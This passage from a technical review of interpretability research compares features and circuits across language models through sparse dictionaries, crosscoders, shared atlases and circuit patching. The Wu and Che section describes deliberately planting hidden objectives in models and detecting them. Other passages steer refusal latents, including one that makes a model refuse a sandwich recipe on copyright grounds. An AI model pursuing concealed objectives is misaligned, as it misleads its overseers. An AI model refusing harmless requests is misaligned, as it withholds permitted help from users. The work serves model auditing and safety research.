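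These figures are more impressive when compared with the baselines. Retraining the dictionary on the same model lowers the average from 1 to 0.806. Using a differently seeded model lowers it by another 0.081, and replacing the transformer with Mamba lowers it by a further 0.044. Most of the mismatch would therefore remain even if the two models were identical. Matching latents also tended to sit at the same relative depth, so a latent from Pythia's layer 5 usually matched one around Mamba's layer 10.

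How many latents have a "good" partner depends on the correlation threshold. A threshold of 0.7 can admit false matches, since b₁ in the example above reached 0.71 with two latents that mean something else. Correlations near 1 are convincing, but Wang and colleagues found that they mostly belong to very simple latents, such as one for a single word, prefix or punctuation mark. Latents for broader themes usually scored between 0.3 and 0.8. Two latents for the same theme may correlate only modestly because each responds more strongly to different examples. Pairs below about 0.2 were mostly uninterpretable.

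Refusal is probably one of the complex cases. If a refusal latent's best match in another model correlates with it at 0.5, the match may be the same feature activating most strongly on different examples, or it may be a latent for formal apologies. We can't tell which from the correlation alone. For the same reason, Wang and colleagues could not identify any feature that belonged to only one of the two architectures.

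The score also depends on which model's latents the search starts from, so a single figure for how much two models share leaves out this difference. Searching Pythia for matches to Mamba's latents gave 0.74, compared with 0.68 in the other direction. The team attributes the difference to Mamba's larger share of simple latents. In the comparison between Pythia and RWKV, a hybrid of transformer and recurrent network, Pythia's latents averaged 0.61 and RWKV's averaged 0.49.

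### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If quite different architectures learn similar things, there may be a general reason. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that neural networks trained on different data and for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of the things outside.

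The argument for convergence starts from the fact that a photograph and its caption both derive from the same scene. To predict images or text well, a model has to capture regularities of the world that produced them. Scale should then make models' representations more similar, for two reasons. Fewer representations work well for a thousand tasks than for ten, so models trained more generally have less room to differ. Larger models can also express more functions, so it is more likely that all of them can learn the best representation.

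Huh and colleagues support this with a comparison of 78 vision models, in which the models that did well on many tasks resembled one another more than the weak ones did. They also compared language models with vision models, using Wikipedia images and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its nearest neighbours among the captions matched a vision model's nearest neighbours among the images. Language models that agreed more with vision models also did better on tests of common sense and mathematics. Earlier experiments showed that a single linear layer can connect a vision model to a language model well enough for the pair to answer questions about pictures.

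Some theory now supports the idea too. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) shows that, for one class of training methods, separately trained models reach the same solution up to a rotation if two kinds of data depict the same world and the training pairs relate the same states of that world. The paper also concludes that predicting the next token is a very inefficient way to reach that solution. Because the theorem establishes a match only up to a rotation, it supports only the weak form of universality, even where it applies.

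### The case against convergence

Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) argue in *Back into Plato's Cave* that the original test was too easy. It used 1,024 image–caption pairs and compared each item's ten nearest neighbours. In such a small collection, the nearest neighbour of a photo of a car may be the only other car, and the image model and the language model agree because there is no closer match. In a collection of millions, the image model's nearest neighbour is a car in the same pose, while the language model's is a caption about the same make.

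When the collection grew from 1,024 to 15 million items, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, or from 1.35 shared neighbours out of ten to less than a tenth of one. Pairs of models of the same kind kept an overlap of 0.35 to 0.62 in equally large collections, so the drop isn't just an effect of the measure. Image and text models still agreed when the neighbourhood grew along with the collection, so they share broad categories but not finer structure.

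Koepke and colleagues also tested 55 language models and found that, among recent ones, higher reasoning scores no longer come with closer agreement with vision models. Longer captions increased agreement only up to about 100 to 250 words. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) disputes part of this, reporting that agreement still rises with capability in newer language models if the captions are informative enough. Both studies find that vision and language models remain far less similar to each other than models of the same kind.

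Another objection concerns the similarity measures. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that wider or deeper networks can get higher similarity scores simply because they are larger. They corrected for this by shuffling the items to estimate the score expected by chance. Global measures such as CKA then showed almost no convergence, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, reply that the correction itself can erase a global trend because of how it handles the choice of the best-matching layers. They consider global convergence an open question.

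*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises the philosophical objection that representations can't be converging to what Huh and colleagues call a statistical model of reality, because that model is not itself a representation. Their mathematical argument also assumes that every sensor records events one-to-one. They partly concede this limitation, pointing out that touch can convey an object's shape but not its colour.

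The dispute about images matters less when comparing language models with each other. Koepke and colleagues gave six language models from different families long descriptions of images and compared how each model arranged the images within a category. The correlations were between 0.94 and 0.98.

### Language models compared with each other

Usama and Chang (2026) offer a more direct challenge in *Convergence Without Understanding*. They compared 16 language models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, on 800 reasoning problems, and argue that the models read a problem in the same way but solve it differently.

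The models' activations were more alike on problems that most models failed (CKA 0.897) than on problems that most solved (0.830), although mathematics showed the opposite pattern. Similarity was high in the layers before a simple classifier could tell whether the model would answer correctly (0.875) and low in the layers after that point (0.274). Removing the information about correctness that carried over between models changed only 1.5% to 5.5% of answers. Models with random weights were more similar to each other (0.864) than trained models were (0.612), which suggests that much of the similarity comes from the architecture.

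If this is right, findings about how models process their input should carry over between models, but findings about how they reach an answer mostly should not. Some of the paper's figures are hard to reconcile, however. Trained models average 0.612 in the comparison with random ones but 0.83 to 0.90 elsewhere. The paper also gives 0.917 for deep layers, much higher than the 0.274 would lead one to expect. The shared information about correctness is also weak. A classifier trained on one model predicted another model's correctness with 66% accuracy, compared with 62.9% for always guessing the more common outcome.

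Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, get a more favourable result for late layers by looking at directions that affect the output. For each word t, they compute

v_t = Jᵀu_t

Here u_t is the vector the model uses to score word t at the output, and J is the average effect that a small change at the chosen layer has on the final layer. The result, v_t, is the direction at the chosen layer that most promotes the word. The researchers computed these directions for 23 language models from the Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo 2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3 families, with up to 32 billion parameters.

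Models from different families arranged 1,456 words with a similarity, measured by centered kernel alignment (CKA), of 0.50 in the first layer and 0.78 at 87% of the models' depth. When the words were shuffled, the CKA was 0.002. The output vectors u_t alone had a CKA of 0.64, so similar output vocabularies explain part of the similarity, but not all of it. Above about a billion parameters, model size made little difference.

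Murphy and Brostow then fitted a rotation between two models on 6,000 words and used it to move the directions of other words from the first model to the second. Adding a moved direction made the second model favour the right word, and the effect was 92% as large as with the best unrestricted linear map. They also moved the difference between "elephant" and "dog" from a Llama model trained only on text into a model that reads images, which then called a dog in a photo an elephant. These shared directions affect a model's output, unlike the information about correctness in Usama and Chang's experiments.

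This is the best evidence so far for the weak form in larger models from different developers, but it doesn't address the hard part of the strong form, which is matching features that have no labels. Each direction here comes with a word, so "elephant" in Llama pairs with "elephant" in Gemma by definition, whereas SAE latents have no such names. A rotation fitted on words could perhaps provide the missing rule for matching refusal latents. Researchers could use it to map a refusal latent's direction into the other model and check whether that model starts refusing, but the experiments only tested words and image classes.

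### Limits of matching latents after training

Lan et al. and Wang et al. each trained or downloaded separate dictionaries and matched them afterwards, instead of training one dictionary for several models. Latents can change with the random seed, and matching separate dictionaries has several other difficulties.

Correlating activations token by token requires both models to split the text into the same tokens. Pythia and Mamba use the same tokenizer, and Lan and colleagues compared only pairs of models that share one. They also tried pairing latents by meaning alone, but got inconsistent results. Murphy and Brostow used only words that are a single token in all five model families, which left 13,369 of the 40,000 most common English words. For Gemma and Qwen latents, researchers could average activations over whole words or sentences, but they would lose any latent that depends on a precise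 position, such as the marker where a refusal begins.

The choice of text also affects the result. With only the English recipe and the French contract from the earlier table, a₁, a₂ and b₁ would all correlate perfectly, because every French text would also be about law. Real corpora have milder versions of the same problem. Wang and colleagues' average for Pythia and Mamba rose from 0.681 on general web text to 0.745 on computer code, with no change to the models. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) makes the same point about measures of geometry, where similarity scores depend on both the models and the inputs.

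Rare latents, which probably include those for refusal, are especially hard to match. A latent that activates once per 100,000 tokens has about a one-in-four chance of appearing in the 30,000 tokens of text that Lan and colleagues used for Pythia.

As with retrained dictionaries, looking for a single match for each latent misses information that the other dictionary divides differently among its latents. *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) therefore recommends comparing groups of latents and whole dictionaries as well as individual latents.

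Finally, models may learn matching features because they were trained on the same text. Pythia and Mamba were both trained on the Pile, a public collection, and any model that predicts the Pile well probably needs a latent for common phrases in it. Developers of newer models use different mixtures of text, but these draw on much of the same web. A matched pair of features is useful for comparing two particular models whatever caused the match, but testing whether language models in general learn a feature would require models whose training texts have little in common.

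## Training one feature dictionary for several models

Separately trained dictionaries often divide the same information differently, so many latents have no clear partner in another model. Researchers can avoid searching for partners by training one dictionary on several models at once. Each latent has the same number in every model but a separate direction in each. Latent 500 in one model therefore corresponds to latent 500 in another, which gives the rule that the fourth premise requires. Joint training also satisfies most of the second premise, since all the models get the same width, L0, loss and training text.

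In the earlier example with French and legal texts, model B's two latents were rotated by 45 degrees relative to model A's. A dictionary trained on both models must use the same pair for both, either "French" and "law" or the rotated pair. Because training forces this match, the match alone is not evidence that the models are alike.

### Crosscoders and their first successors

Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the crosscoder in 2024. Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, used a version that works as follows:

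1. Both models read the same text.
2. Each model's encoder turns its activation into raw scores, one for each latent.
3. The crosscoder averages the two sets of scores and keeps only the largest, which gives one list of active latents for both models.
4. Each model's decoder rebuilds that model's activation from the list.

Training minimises the sum of the two reconstruction errors. Researchers can then see which model a latent serves by comparing the lengths of its decoder directions, aᵢ in model A and bᵢ in model B:

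Rᵢ = ‖aᵢ‖ / (‖aᵢ‖ + ‖bᵢ‖)

A value of 0.5 means both models use the latent equally, and a value near 1 means almost only A does. Crosscoders tend to learn latents with values near 0.5, because a latent that helps rebuild both activations reduces two errors at once. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described this bias in 2025. Jiralerspong and Bricken saw it in artificial data, where every type of crosscoder they tried learned concepts found in only one model later than shared ones.

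They therefore reserved 5% of the latents for one model or the other and blocked the other model's decoder from using them. They trained this version on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, with 131,072 latents and 100 million activation pairs. It learned a Qwen latent for agreement with the Chinese Communist Party's positions and a Llama latent for American exceptionalism. Changing the strength of each latent changed its model's answers in the expected way. An ordinary crosscoder learned only a broad version of the Qwen latent.

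A second comparison gave a result closer to the refusal example. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b has a latent that controls refusals on copyright grounds. The other model, a Qwen3 model that DeepSeek had trained further, does not refuse in this way, a difference the researchers had not known about beforehand. When they weakened the latent, gpt-oss-20b stopped refusing, and when they strengthened it, the model refused on copyright grounds to give a recipe for a peanut butter and jelly sandwich.

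Such findings are useful leads, but most of the exclusive latents did not correspond to a meaningful difference in behaviour. The results also varied with the random seed. The party latent appeared with all three seeds tested and the American one with two. "Exclusive" means only that the other model has no corresponding direction, and Llama may well know the Party's positions without one.

A crosscoder averages scores from all its models, so researchers have to run every model even if they want to study only one. *Universal Sparse Autoencoders* (Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues, 2025), or USAE, removes this requirement. At each training step, USAE encodes the activations of one randomly chosen model, and every model's decoder has to rebuild its own model's activations from that code. SPARC, a 2026 method by Nasiri-Sarvi and colleagues, adds up the codes of all the models and uses the largest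 totals to choose which latents are active. Both groups developed their methods outside language models, mainly for models that process images.

In both methods, each model still has its own direction for every latent. Zhu and Luo (2026), in *Learning a Unified Cross-Model Semantic Dictionary via Gated Bottleneck Sparse Autoencoders*, object that the models therefore share only the latents' numbering. Their method first projects the activations of several image models into a space of common size. All the models then use one encoder and one shared set of directions, and each model also has a private set for what the shared set misses. The shared directions alone explained 54% of the variance, and adding the private ones raised this to 60%. The shared set also explained about half the variance in CLIP, an image model that was not used in training. However, training rewards the models for activating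 the same latents on the same image, so their latents agree partly because the method trains for agreement.

### Aligning text across tokenizers

Shared training needs pairs of activations from the same piece of text, and matching them is difficult when language models use different tokenizers. Suppose one model splits the text "in 1989" into "in" and " 1989", while another splits it into "in", " 198" and "9". The first tokens match and form a pair. The next tokens, " 1989" and " 198", do not match, so the alignment program extends the shorter piece, adding "9" to " 198" to match " 1989". It keeps the activation at the last token of each piece, because by then both models have read the same characters.

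Jiralerspong and Bricken devised this procedure for two models. *SharedSAE* (Ognev, Vasson and colleagues, 2026) adapted it to four, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. In 93% of cases, all four models had the same single token, so no piece needed extending. Matching failed partway through only 9 of about 11,500 stretches of text, when a piece grew longer than 16 tokens. Seven of these contained Khmer, Hebrew or Lao, and the other two contained long strings of digits. Different tokenizers are therefore a much smaller obstacle on English web text than earlier studies of matching suggested by comparing only models that shared a tokenizer.

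However, the procedure skips special tokens, including the markers in a chat template. This makes no difference for base models run on web pages, but for chat models it could leave out the position where an upcoming refusal is easiest to detect.

### How SharedSAE chooses latents

Ognev and colleagues trained one dictionary of 32,768 latents on the base versions of Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. They read the residual stream at about 85% of each model's depth, on about 4 million aligned positions. Each model m has its own encoder, which turns its activation xₘ into a code aₘ over the shared latents:

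aₘ = ReLU(Wₘ(xₘ − bₘ) + c)

The models then vote on which 128 latents will be active. Each code is divided by its length before the program adds them up:

I = TopK(Σₘ aₘ/‖aₘ‖)

Dividing each model's code by its length keeps a model with large activations from dominating the choice of latents. Suppose two models share three latents, only one of which can be active. Model A's code is (3, 4, 0), with length 5, and model B's is (0, 60, 80), with length 100. The plain sum is (3, 64, 80), so the third latent is selected, although model A doesn't use it. After division by length, the codes are (0.6, 0.8, 0) and (0, 0.6, 0.8). Their sum is (0.6, 1.4, 0.8), so the second latent is selected, which both models use. In the real data, Gemma's activations are far larger than the other models'. Gemma had 93% of the vote without the division, and each model had about a quarter with it.

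The vote determines only which latents are active. Each model keeps its own values for them, and its decoder rebuilds its activation from those values. In a second training task, each model's code, rescaled, must also rebuild the other three models' activations through their decoders. This pushes each latent to represent the same content in all four models. When Ognev and colleagues left this task out of an earlier, smaller version, each model still rebuilt its own activations about as well, but the variance that one model's code explained in another model fell from 60% to 4%.

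Half of the training steps use one randomly picked model to select the latents for all four. Without them, the dictionary would work badly for anyone who wanted to run only one model. In the same smaller version, these steps raised the variance explained from 16% to 73% when only Gemma was used to select the latents.

### Results on four small models

Ognev and colleagues compared SharedSAE with three other shared dictionaries and with separate dictionaries for each model, all trained on the same text. In the table, SharedSAE and SPARC reconstruct each model's activations using only that model's vote. The last column shows how much of the model's ability to predict text remains when the reconstruction replaces the original activation. A score of 1 means no loss, and 0 means the reconstruction is no better than the average activation.

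| Method | Variance explained in own model | Variance explained in other models | Prediction preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate dictionaries | 0.831 | not applicable | 0.963 |
| SharedSAE | 0.803 | 0.749 | 0.957 |
| USAE | 0.760 | 0.640 | 0.925 |
| SPARC | 0.613 | 0.663 | 0.770 |
| Crosscoder | 0.574 | not applicable | 0.882 |

SharedSAE explains 96.6% as much variance as separate dictionaries do. The low averages for SPARC and the crosscoder come largely from Gemma, where they explain only 25% and 23% of the variance. Without Gemma, the averages are 0.80 for SharedSAE, 0.75 for USAE, 0.73 for SPARC and 0.69 for the crosscoder. SharedSAE still leads, but much of its advantage in the table comes from its better results on Gemma, whose activations are unusually large.

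With each model voting alone, the typical SharedSAE latent's values in two models had a correlation of 0.785, compared with 0.428 for separate dictionaries, where each latent was paired with its best match in the other model. Of the 50 positions where a latent was most active in each model, a median of 31.5 were the same for SharedSAE and 13.5 for separate dictionaries.

As a same-model baseline, two separate dictionaries for Qwen3, trained with different seeds, reached a correlation of 0.770 when matched in the same way. SharedSAE's correlation between different models is slightly higher. Since Qwen3 cannot resemble Gemma more than it resembles itself, much of the mismatch between separate dictionaries likely comes from arbitrary choices in training, which joint training makes once for all the models.

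SharedSAE also found very few latents specific to one model. On 20,000 tokens of text, 1,397 latents looked specific to a single model. On 100,000 tokens, only 305 of them still did, and 497 were shared. After further checks, 24 latents remained that were active in only one model, or 0.07% of the dictionary. Showing that a latent is missing from a model therefore requires a large sample of text. SharedSAE is also poorly suited to finding differences, because every latent has to help reconstruct the other models' activations. Reserved latents would work better for finding a refusal latent that only one model has.

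### Adding a model to a finished dictionary

To add new models without retraining the shared dictionary, Ognev and colleagues froze it and trained only an encoder and a decoder for each new model, using the latents selected for the original models as a guide. They tested this by leaving out each of the four models in turn and adding it later. After less than an hour of training on one graphics processor, the added model reached on average 98% of the variance that its own dictionary explained. Qwen3.5-2B, which replaces ordinary attention with a less computationally demanding form in three of every four layers, reached 97%. Hunyuan-1.8B, from the Chinese company Tencent, did as well as with its own dictionary.

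Wu and Che (2026), in *Reference Feature Atlases for Mechanistic Auditing of Language Models*, separate old and new models more strictly. They train a dictionary of 65,536 latents, the atlas, on a reference panel of four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Researchers interpret its latents once. To add a new model, they run the same text through the panel and the new model. The panel's activations alone determine the code z, and they fit a single matrix D so that Dz is as close as possible to the new model's activation h.

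The new model has no encoder, so it never influences which latents are active. If the panel activates a latent for protest permits, that latent counts as active for the new model too. The length of that latent's column in D indicates how strongly it contributes to the new model's reconstruction. The atlas is therefore better suited to measuring how much of a new model's activations the panel can predict than to finding what the new model detects by itself.

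The fit was clearly worse for models outside the panel. The share of variance left unexplained was 0.31 to 0.53 for panel members, compared with 0.59 for Mistral and 0.73 for Qwen2.5, which were outside it. An auditor using this atlas would therefore see only about a quarter of Qwen's variance. When Qwen was part of another panel, its unexplained share was 0.53, so exclusion from the panel explains much of the gap. Replacing a model's activations with the atlas's reconstruction also damaged Qwen's predictions far more than Mistral's.

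Wu and Che trained a second, smaller dictionary on the residual h − Dz, which contains whatever the panel's latents could not reconstruct. To test it, they gave Mistral and Qwen hidden objectives by adding small sets of extra weights. The objectives were to promote an invented dessert brand, to defend Ptolemy's epicycles, and to speak up for the Flying Spaghetti Monster. They then ranked the residual latents by how much more active each was on text showing the objective than on ordinary answers.

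The planted objective ranked first in all six paired runs, three seeds for each of the two model families. Suppressing the six strongest directions eliminated the behaviour. On Mistral, the best relevant latent ranked about 12th in an ordinary SAE and 9th in a crosscoder. This comparison probably favours the atlas, though, because the residual dictionary was trained on 360 transcripts that included the planted behaviour, while the other two were trained on 400 million tokens. A small dictionary trained on text full of one dessert brand is likely to devote a latent to it, with or without an atlas. The test also requires the auditor to already have prompts that bring out the hidden objective.

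Wu and Che looked for atlas latents that were more active when a harmful request was followed by the start of a refusal than by the start of a compliant answer. Adding the ten strongest directions raised Mistral's refusals of harmful requests from 28% to 58% and Qwen's from 74% to 98%, and neither model refused any harmless request. Latents learned from other models can therefore increase refusals in a model that had no part in training them. But Mistral and Qwen were added to two different atlases, so the result does not show that the same refusal latent works in both.

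### A shared space before the dictionary

In *One Adapter Pair per Model*, Kim, Mun and Han (2026) learn a shared space for the models' activations before training an SAE. The space has 3,072 dimensions and no sparse latents. Each model has one adapter that maps its activations into the space and one that maps them back. They train the adapters to reconstruct activations accurately within and between models, and to pull vectors for the same text together while pushing those for different texts apart. They then train one ordinary SAE on the shared vectors from four models.

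The measure of agreement is the Jaccard overlap, the number of latents active in both models divided by the number active in either. Each model has 32 active latents at a time. If 24 of them are the same in both models, 40 different latents are active in total, and the overlap is 24/40, or 0.6. Pairs of the four original models scored 0.59 to 0.61. Pairs with OLMo-2-7B, which was added after the SAE was finished, scored 0.60 to 0.61. Random sets would score about 0.001.

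The lack of any drop for OLMo suggests that a model added later can use the same latent numbering as the others. But OLMo's adapter had been trained to place its vectors where the other models' vectors already were, and an SAE that receives nearly the same vector from two models will activate many of the same latents. The shared SAE was also less accurate. Its reconstructions raised the models' prediction loss by 0.19 to 0.40, compared with 0.06 to 0.13 for SAEs trained on each model separately.

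Kim and colleagues also trained simple classifiers on the shared vectors of the four original models. The classifier they call "refusal" did as well on OLMo, without adjustment, as on those models. But it had learned to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones, so this result shows that OLMo represents harmfulness in a compatible way, which a model can do while still complying with harmful requests.

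### Plain-language labels as the common unit

Researchers might not need a shared dictionary if latents from different models had reliable English descriptions, because they could compare the descriptions instead. Lan and colleagues got inconsistent results when they paired latents from separate dictionaries by meaning. A shared dictionary allows a cleaner test of the descriptions because its latents are already paired, so researchers can check whether a description written for one model also fits the others.

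For each of 90 latents, Ognev and colleagues had four labels written, one from each model's top examples, before comparing them. For 88 latents, all four labels described the same concept. Most of these latents responded to words, phrases or grammatical patterns, and 15 responded to more abstract topics or ways of writing. The 90 latents came from a pool selected partly for having values that agreed across models, so the rate of matching labels is probably lower for the whole dictionary.

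A second test scored how clearly each label picked out its latent, using 100 latents chosen only by how often they were active. Of the combinations of label and model, 10.6% reached a clarity of 0.9 out of 1, which is about as good as the 4% to 10% for separate dictionaries. Labels that reached 0.9 in at least one model averaged 0.85 across all four. Good labels therefore transfer fairly well, but most latents don't have one.

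Labels are also too coarse to identify a latent. In Ognev and colleagues' examples, latents 2727 and 20781 in the same dictionary are both labeled "word-initial uppercase fragment". Latents from different models that share a label may be just as distinct. A label based on what activates a latent can also miss what the latent does. Jiralerspong and Bricken found a gpt-oss-20b latent with the automatic label "OpenAI", but strengthening the latent made the model identify itself as ChatGPT.

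Kim and colleagues tried to transfer a whole interpreter, a natural language autoencoder built for Qwen2.5-7B, to other models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used this kind of tool to turn activations into readable text. Kim's team moved activations from the other models through the shared space into Qwen's space and gave them to the unchanged interpreter. A classifier then predicted which of nine kinds of text each description came from. It was right 95% of the time for Qwen's own activations, 88% to 94% for the four original models, and 85% for OLMo.

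More than two thirds of OLMo's errors involved texts about sentiment. The classifier recognised only 6% of the descriptions of these texts, although a classifier that read OLMo's vectors in the shared space directly could detect sentiment well. The information was in the vectors but was lost when they were turned into descriptions. A researcher who had only the English descriptions might have concluded that OLMo doesn't represent sentiment.

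### Agreement that comes from training

Joint training can create the agreement between models that it is supposed to measure. When the active latents are selected jointly, every model has the same ones by construction, so part of any correlation between the models comes from the shared selection. Training is also biased toward latents that serve several models, as Mishra-Sharma and colleagues described, which adds to this agreement.

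When all the models voted together, the median correlation for SPARC's latents was 0.94, higher than SharedSAE's 0.90. When each model voted alone, SPARC's median fell to 0.00, while SharedSAE's fell only to 0.79. The 0.00 understates how much SPARC shares, because it comes from the many rarely active latents that only some of the models used widely. Two SPARC models voting alone still had about half of their chosen latents in common on each token. Even so, judging by joint voting alone would lead to the wrong conclusion that SPARC shares more than SharedSAE.

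Testing each model alone is a necessary check, and SharedSAE passes it. Ognev and colleagues also repeated the test on Wikipedia, which the dictionary was not trained on, and the median correlation was 0.72. But testing a model alone removes the others only during the test, after the encoders have already been trained to produce codes that work for the other models.

In the example of the French and legal texts, model B's own dictionary had no latent for French, but the information was there, spread over two latents. An encoder trained alongside model A could easily learn to combine them and activate a "French" latent for B as well. Agreement would then show that French can be read from both models' activations, but not that B represents French as a single unit. The results for models added later have the same limit, because their encoders also learn to reproduce the features chosen for the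 original models.

Better evidence comes from effects that training never rewarded. Ognev and colleagues strengthened individual latents in each model and listed the 30 tokens that each change promoted most. The lists for the same latent in two models typically overlapped by 0.19, compared with 0.00 for mismatched latents. This probably understates the similarity, because translations counted as different tokens. For example, a latent for rock layers promoted "sedimentary" in Gemma and Chinese words with the same meaning in Qwen. In a separate test with 12 latents, strengthening those for broad topics moved the text of several models towards the same topic, but strengthening those that detected single tokens did not. The researchers call this a partial alignment of function, which seems right.

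Usama and Chang's results suggest two reasons for caution about shared dictionaries, although they did not study such dictionaries themselves. First, pairs of models that gave different answers to a problem had more similar activations (0.95) than pairs that gave the same answer (0.91), so similar internals need not mean similar behaviour. Second, they measured high similarity between untrained models. An encoder could probably detect the current word in the activations of two untrained models too, and many shared latents, such as the ones for "free" and "United" in SharedSAE, do little more than that. Training a shared dictionary on untrained models would show how much of the agreement requires learning.

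Joint training can also produce false differences. According to Wu and Che, Minder and colleagues showed in 2025 that crosscoders trained with the older penalty on the sum of the latents' values misidentify some latents as specific to one model. For this reason, newer methods mostly use a version of TopK. Reserving latents for each model can also produce false differences. In Jiralerspong and Bricken's artificial data, it recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also increased the number of false ones. Researchers who report a shared or exclusive latent should therefore say whether their training method is biased toward finding shared or exclusive latents.

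### Results relative to a panel

A frozen dictionary could give interpretability a shared set of units, much as the metre does for length. Another seed would have produced different latents, but that would not matter much if every study used the same dictionary. Dictionaries trained on different panels have incompatible units, however, and Wu and Che never compare latent numbers across their two atlases.

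The choice of panel models also determines which latents count as unusual. In the residual of Qwen2.5, Wu and Che found a group of latents for continuations that justify emergency powers, suspending media during unrest, and putting law and order above individual rights. Suppressing them reduced the share of answers framed around law and order from 100% to 42% on the prompts tested. The four panel models all came from Western developers. If the panel had included a Chinese model, the atlas might have absorbed these latents, and Qwen would not have stood out. A fault that all the panel models share would not appear in the residual.

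Some studies choose models that are likely to agree. Kim and colleagues first tested whether a simple linear map could connect each of nine candidate models to Llama-3.2-3B. Four passed, with matching rates of about 99%, and five failed, with rates below 5%, including Mistral-7B, Gemma-3-4B and Phi-3.5-mini. The overlap of 0.6 therefore applies only to models that had already passed this test. The failures may be due as much to the linear map as to the models. Mistral fitted Wu and Che's atlas better than Qwen did, and a smaller Gemma 3 model works in SharedSAE once its large activations no longer dominate the vote.

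Most of the models are also small. The models in SharedSAE's original panel all have between 1 and 2 billion parameters, and the researchers trained the dictionary on English text, using activations from one depth. Kim and colleagues went up to Qwen3-14B, whose activations they could still match to the right text almost every time. But mapping its rescaled activations into the shared space and back preserved only 59% of their variance, compared with about 98% for the smaller models the space was built on. If a refusal latent seemed to be missing from Qwen3-14B, the adapter might have lost it before it reached the dictionary.

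## Whether different models use the same circuits

The fourth premise requires a rule for matching parts of one model to parts of another. This rule must cover circuits as well as latents, because two models that both represent refusal may still use different computations to determine when to refuse. The method researchers use to find circuits also affects the comparison.

### How researchers find a circuit

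The standard example is indirect object identification (IOI). Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave an apple to", a model should continue with "Mary". Researchers measure success as the logit of "Mary" minus the logit of "John".

Activation patching tests which components produce this difference. It needs a corrupted prompt with the same number of tokens and a different answer. Changing the second "John" to "Mary" works, because the right continuation is then "John". The researcher runs the model three times:

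1. Run it on the original prompt and store all the activations.
2. Run it on the corrupted prompt and store those too.
3. Run it on the original prompt again, but give one component its activation from the corrupted run, and let the rest of the computation continue.

Suppose the logit difference is 3 on the original prompt and −3 on the corrupted one. If replacing one attention head's activation with its value from the corrupted run lowers the difference from 3 to 1, that head accounts for a third of the gap. Researchers can also patch in the other direction, putting an original activation into the corrupted run to see whether it restores the original answer.

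The same test works on an edge, the connection through which one component reads another's output. But it takes one run per edge, and GPT-2 small alone has on the order of 10,000 edges. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates all the effects at once from gradients. In slightly simplified notation from Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Patching*, the edge from component u to component v gets the score

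s(u→v) = (a_corr − a_clean) · ∇M(x_clean)

Here a is the output activation of u, and ∇M is the gradient of the logit difference with respect to v's input. The estimate fails where the gradient is zero. Suppose the logit difference equals a head's activation up to 1 and stays at 1 beyond that, and the activation is 3 on the original prompt and 0 on the corrupted one. Patching the head would lower the logit difference from 1 to 0, but the gradient at 3 is zero, so EAP scores the head as irrelevant.

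EAP-IG, the version with integrated gradients, averages the gradient over m points between the two prompts:

s(u→v) = (a_corr − a_clean) · (1/m) Σₖ ∇M(xₖ), where xₖ = x_corr + (k/m)(x_clean − x_corr)

If the head's activation rises evenly along this path, ten steps evaluate the gradient at activations of 0.3, 0.6, 0.9 and so on up to 3. The gradient is 1 at the first three points and 0 at the others, so the average is 0.3 and the score is −3 × 0.3 = −0.9, compared with a true effect of −1.

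Researchers keep the highest-scoring edges or components as the circuit and check how much of the behaviour it reproduces on its own. The usual measure is faithfulness:

F = (M_circuit − M_corrupted) / (M_full − M_corrupted)

M_circuit is the logit difference when everything outside the circuit gets its activation from the corrupted run. If M_circuit is 2.4 in the example, the circuit's faithfulness is (2.4 + 3)/6, or 0.9.

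Kevin Wang's team had already worked out by hand, in 2022, a circuit of 26 heads for this task in GPT-2 small. Some heads detect that "John" occurs twice, S-inhibition heads suppress the repeated name, and name-mover heads copy the other name to the output. Later studies often check their findings against this circuit.

### What researchers can compare instead of heads

Researchers can't use the numbers of GPT-2's name-mover heads to find the corresponding heads in another model, because the numbering is arbitrary and the models may have different numbers of heads. Pythia-410m has 24 layers of 16 heads, while the larger Pythia-1b has 16 layers of 8. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) count 80,581 edges in Pythia-410m and 10,009 in Pythia-1b, so the share of edges two circuits have in common is undefined between these models.

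Researchers can compare the roles that heads play in different models. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (Xu, 2026) scores every head as a possible name mover by dividing its attention to the indirect object by its attention to the subject. A head that gives 0.40 of its attention to "Mary", the indirect object, and at most 0.05 to either mention of "John", the subject, scores at least 8, and this score means the same in any model. Researchers can also compare the relative depth of two circuits, or how much each model reuses the same components for different tasks. The most direct comparison is of effects, such as how much accuracy each model loses without its name movers.

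All of these comparisons need a same-model baseline, as matching latents did.

### Circuits within one model

In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tested five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. For each of 1,000 examples per task, they took the top 10% of components as the example's circuit, where a component is an attention head or a whole MLP. The task's circuit was made up of the components that appeared in at least half of the examples' circuits. With EAP-IG, the task's circuit typically covered 88.6% of an example's circuit, so circuits were consistent across examples of the same task.

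The circuits were not specific to their tasks, though. Removing a task's own circuit lowered accuracy on that task by only 0.7 percentage points more than removing another task's circuit did. Much of the overlap came from MLPs that every task needs. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLPs.

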